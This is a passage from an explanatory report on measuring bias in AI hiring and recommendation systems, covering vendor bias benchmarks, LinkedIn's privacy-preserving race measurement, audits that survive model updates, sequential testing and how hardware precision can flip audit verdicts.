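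Anthropic also tests whether the model treats opposing political views evenly, using 1,350 pairs of prompts, one for each combination of 150 topics and nine types of task. Without a system prompt (a deployer's standing instructions to the model), Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%. If the score is the share of pairs it handled evenly, the overall margin of error is about 0.7 points. But each topic has only nine pairs, so a model that handled all nine evenly could still fail on up to 28% of similar requests about that topic.

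In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a test with more than 600 conversations. In each one, the user gives a name typical of men or of women, then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." Another model, GPT-4o, rates whether the answers differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. OpenAI chose prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, was often biased. It estimates that these prompts are about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in typical use.

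Choosing hard prompts is a sensible way to study a rare harm because it produces more failures to count, but the factor of ten may not carry over to a new model. The prompts count as hard because GPT-4o-mini did badly on them, and GPT-5.6 may have other weaknesses that they miss. The text also gives no confidence interval or pass mark. Even if a model showed no harmful difference in 600 conversations, the 3/n upper bound would be 0.5%. Dividing that by ten still allows up to 50,000 cases in 100 million uses. The test covers only sex, so it provides no evidence about race.

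### Measuring race without storing it

Even a company with millions of users may not know the race of most of them. LinkedIn's voluntary survey has collected race data from only about 6% of its US members. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company still measures fairness by race.

The 6% of LinkedIn members who answered the survey are a lot of people, but they chose to answer and differ from those who didn't. The company tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected estimates had the right direction, but the team couldn't establish their correct size, and it would have had to repeat the correction for every system it tested. It chose instead to combine the survey answers with BISG probabilities and count each member fractionally in each group.

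LinkedIn also didn't want a table that linked members to races, which somebody could later misuse. Its system splits the work between a testing team, which has the race probabilities, and a product team, which has the results of the AI system under test:

1. The testing team replaces about 5% of the survey answers with a different category at random and blurs the most confident BISG estimates. This makes it hard to tell who answered the survey.
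2. Both teams encrypt their members' identities in a way that lets them match records without reading each other's lists.
3. The product team encrypts each member's result with a method that allows others to add results, or multiply them by known numbers, without decrypting them.
4. The testing team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's probability of belonging to a group, and adds up the products.
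5. The product team decrypts only the totals and calculates each group's weighted average. Both teams then delete the records of individual members.

The encryption barely reduces accuracy. On artificial data with known answers, covering 40,000 searches, the results were within 0.0003 of the true values. The larger errors come from BISG and from the choice of people to measure.

Osoba and colleagues report results for two systems. One ranks members, and they tested whether a person ranked just below someone from another group turned out to be the better match. Six racial groups form 15 pairs, each in two possible orders, and some of these would be rare even on LinkedIn. The team therefore compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members, as a single group, with everybody else. Merging the groups gives the test more power, but it can hide a disparity in a small group. If Native American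 members made up 2% of the merged group and a system cut their selection rate from 30% to 15%, the merged rate would fall only to 29.7%.

The other system recommends items to members. The team kept all six groups and measured how close each member's list came to the ideal order. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped, so the system counted as having low bias. But every group scored less than 80% of the average for all the data. That can't happen if the groups together make up the whole population, so the people tested must have differed from the system's users as a whole. The team had excluded members outside the United States and in certain states with their own privacy laws.

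Flagging a tool when two groups' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap is a poor standard for both large and small samples. The intervals for our million men and million women don't overlap, so this rule would flag a ratio of 0.99. At our firm, it would flag the tool only if five or fewer of the 40 Black applicants advanced, the same cutoff as Fisher's exact test.

The intervals also reflect only chance, as Osoba and colleagues acknowledge. The intervals leave out the errors from weighting by BISG, which made a gap of 54.6 points appear to be 24.1 in the North Carolina voter data.

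Few companies could copy the system. Testing it cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable program run by a single team. It also depends on American census tables, and European Union members share no equivalent set of categories.

### Audits that outlast an update

A vendor may replace its model soon after an audit. Auditing every new version from scratch is expensive, so it would help to know in advance which updates leave the audited disparity unchanged.

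An earlier proposal had the vendor keep the model's answers the same on a fixed set of cases when updating the model. Ajarra and Basu object in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) that a set large enough to guarantee the audit's result also determines nearly everything else about the model, so the vendor can hardly change it. They propose that the vendor instead declare the family of models from which it will choose the next version. The auditor then uses cases labeled by the current model to find members of that family whose gap in selection rates is within a tolerance ε of the current model's. The vendor can switch to any of those models and keep the audit's result.

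For a finite list of candidates, the number of cases the auditor needs grows in proportion to:

(18 / ε²) × ln(8 × number of candidates / δ)

Here δ is the accepted chance of a wrong answer. With 1,000 candidates, a tolerance of five points and δ of 5%, the formula, taken at face value, gives about 86,000 cases. A tolerance of one point gives 2.2 million. The number of candidates matters much less, since a million would need only about 58% more cases than a thousand. The formula's guarantee holds for any data, so an auditor would often need fewer cases.

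Ajarra and Basu tested the idea with 1,000 cases from records of criminal defendants and of students. The original model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, and the vendor planned to replace it with a neural network or a set of decision trees. They write that the error in the estimated gap was below their tolerance of half a point, but their summary of results at 1,000 cases lists errors of 2.3 points for the defendants and 0.8 for the students. An error of 2.3 points is large when the pass mark is five points.

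They also prove that if the family is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no number of cases is enough. An audit can therefore remain valid after an update only if the vendor accepts some limit on what it may change. They leave large language models, which change especially often, to future work.

A deployer that has kept its old cases can do a simpler check by running both versions of the system on them and counting the decisions that change. If an update changes the decisions for 1% of the women and 2% of the men, the gap between their selection rates on those cases can't have moved by more than three percentage points.

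### Testing as the data arrive

A vendor that repeatedly tests its system as data comes in is more likely to get a false alarm. If it runs an ordinary z-test at the 5% level after every tenth of its data, a fair system will fail at least one of the ten tests about 19% of the time. Sequential tests use stricter stopping rules, so the auditor can check the results after every case without raising the overall false-alarm rate above 5%.

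Pitsiorlas and colleagues' sequential audit, which allows an inconclusive verdict, also needed more or less data depending on how much of the model's output the auditor could see. They tested a model that predicts income from Californian census data, with a true gap of 9.2 points between the sexes and a tolerance of five. On average, the auditor needed 2,349 cases when seeing only the final decisions, 2,157 when seeing the model's probability scores, and 708 when seeing the raw numbers from which the model calculates those scores.

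This suggests that auditors could test a system with far fewer cases if the vendor shared its raw scores. But such an audit measures the gap in average scores, not the gap in decisions, and the two can differ. Sharing scores also doesn't always help. When Pitsiorlas and colleagues compared the same model's true positive rates, where the two-point gap was within the tolerance, using the scores cut the average audit from 2,711 cases to 1,060, but most audits that used them were inconclusive.

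Stopping early also has a drawback. Using decisions only, the sequential audit found the 9.2-point violation in 75% of runs and was inconclusive in the rest, while an ordinary test on all 4,000 cases found it every time. Each audit had only 20 runs, so even one that made no errors could still have an error rate of up to 14%. If the vendor updates the model partway through, the auditor has to start counting again.

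### The same model on different hardware

An audit's verdict can change even if nobody updates the model, because computers round numbers and companies often run large models with fewer digits to save time and money. If the threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.5003 on one machine may be 0.4998 on another, which changes the decision.

*Same Model, Different People*, from November 2026, measures the effect of changing how a computer does a model's calculations. Zhang and Chu kept the model, test records, threshold and audit software fixed. They used data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. Most of their models were conventional, but one was a language model with four billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

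Changing only the arithmetic precision changed at most 41 of the language model's 204,204 decisions and none of the planned verdicts. The low-precision setups that companies commonly use, which can also round the numbers stored in the model, changed up to 4% of the decisions in one task.

The pass mark was a gap of five points. The language model and two of the conventional models received 60 pass-or-fail verdicts. In 17 of these, the confidence interval for the gap included the pass mark, so chance alone could have reversed the verdict. The low-precision setups changed six of those 17 verdicts and none of the other 43. For a second language model, with 24 billion parameters, they changed two of the five uncertain verdicts and none of the other 15. No setup changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule.

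The pattern is plausible, since a small change can move a result across the pass mark only if the result is already close to it. The pattern isn't guaranteed to hold, though. Zhang and Chu sorted the first set of verdicts after seeing the results, although they fixed the rule for the second model in advance. At a different decision threshold, one low-precision setup passed a test that the original had failed, even though the original's interval ran from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

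One of the changed verdicts shows that a pass can be misleading. Running the larger model at low precision raised the share of people it selected from 45% to 54% and cut the gap between men and women from 5.7 points to 4.2, so it passed. When Zhang and Chu made it select the same number of people as before, the gap was 5.4 points and it failed.

Some people also got a different decision depending on which machine handled their case, though the overall statistics barely moved. One graphics processor changed 41 of the smaller model's decisions and another from the same manufacturer changed 39, but only about 22 people had their decisions changed by both.

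*Same Model, Different People* recommends that the auditor, not the company, list the acceptable setups before testing, run each at least twice and publish the range of results alongside the confidence interval. If the verdict depends on the setup, the auditor should test the one that customers use. A customer of an online service can't currently verify which setup that is. In our firm's case, changing 4% of decisions would affect one or two of the 40 Black applicants, which could turn its pass into a failure.

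### What a vendor's audit tells the small firm

A vendor's audit of millions of applicants can rule out a large average disparity, which our firm could never do with its own records. This is useful evidence when choosing between vendors. But the result applies only to the version, settings, customers and threshold the vendor tested, and our firm may use a different version, recruit different people and choose its own threshold.

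The threshold is the easiest of these to fix. In the earlier example, a tool's impact ratio was 0.80 at the median but 0.63 for an employer that advanced only the top 10% of White applicants. If the vendor published the share of each group that scored above each possible cut-off, our firm could find the ratio at its own cut-off. At a 10% selection rate, ruling out a ratio below 0.8 for a fair tool takes about 2,270 people per group, which a large vendor will often have. Our firm would need about 1,500 Black applicants, which would take more than 37 years to collect.

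However, published scores can't show how results differ between customers. In the pymetrics records, the pooled ratio was 0.90, even though 82 positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. The vendor should therefore also publish how much the ratio varies between customers.

If the tool runs on a general-purpose language model, the instructions that a vendor or employer adds can also change its behavior a great deal. For example, Anthropic's latest model responded appropriately in 60% of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, and in 94% with the instructions used on the company's own website. That test didn't measure bias. Anthropic ran the bias benchmark without a system prompt, so the scores don't describe the model as employers use it to screen résumés.

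*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* points out that researchers still know little about how a developer's choices affect fairness in later uses. It argues that deployers, who are closer to the people affected, should run their own rigorous evaluations. For our firm, that means testing the system with matched pairs of résumés. The firm should also ask the vendor to report every new version or change of setup, so that it knows when to repeat the tests.
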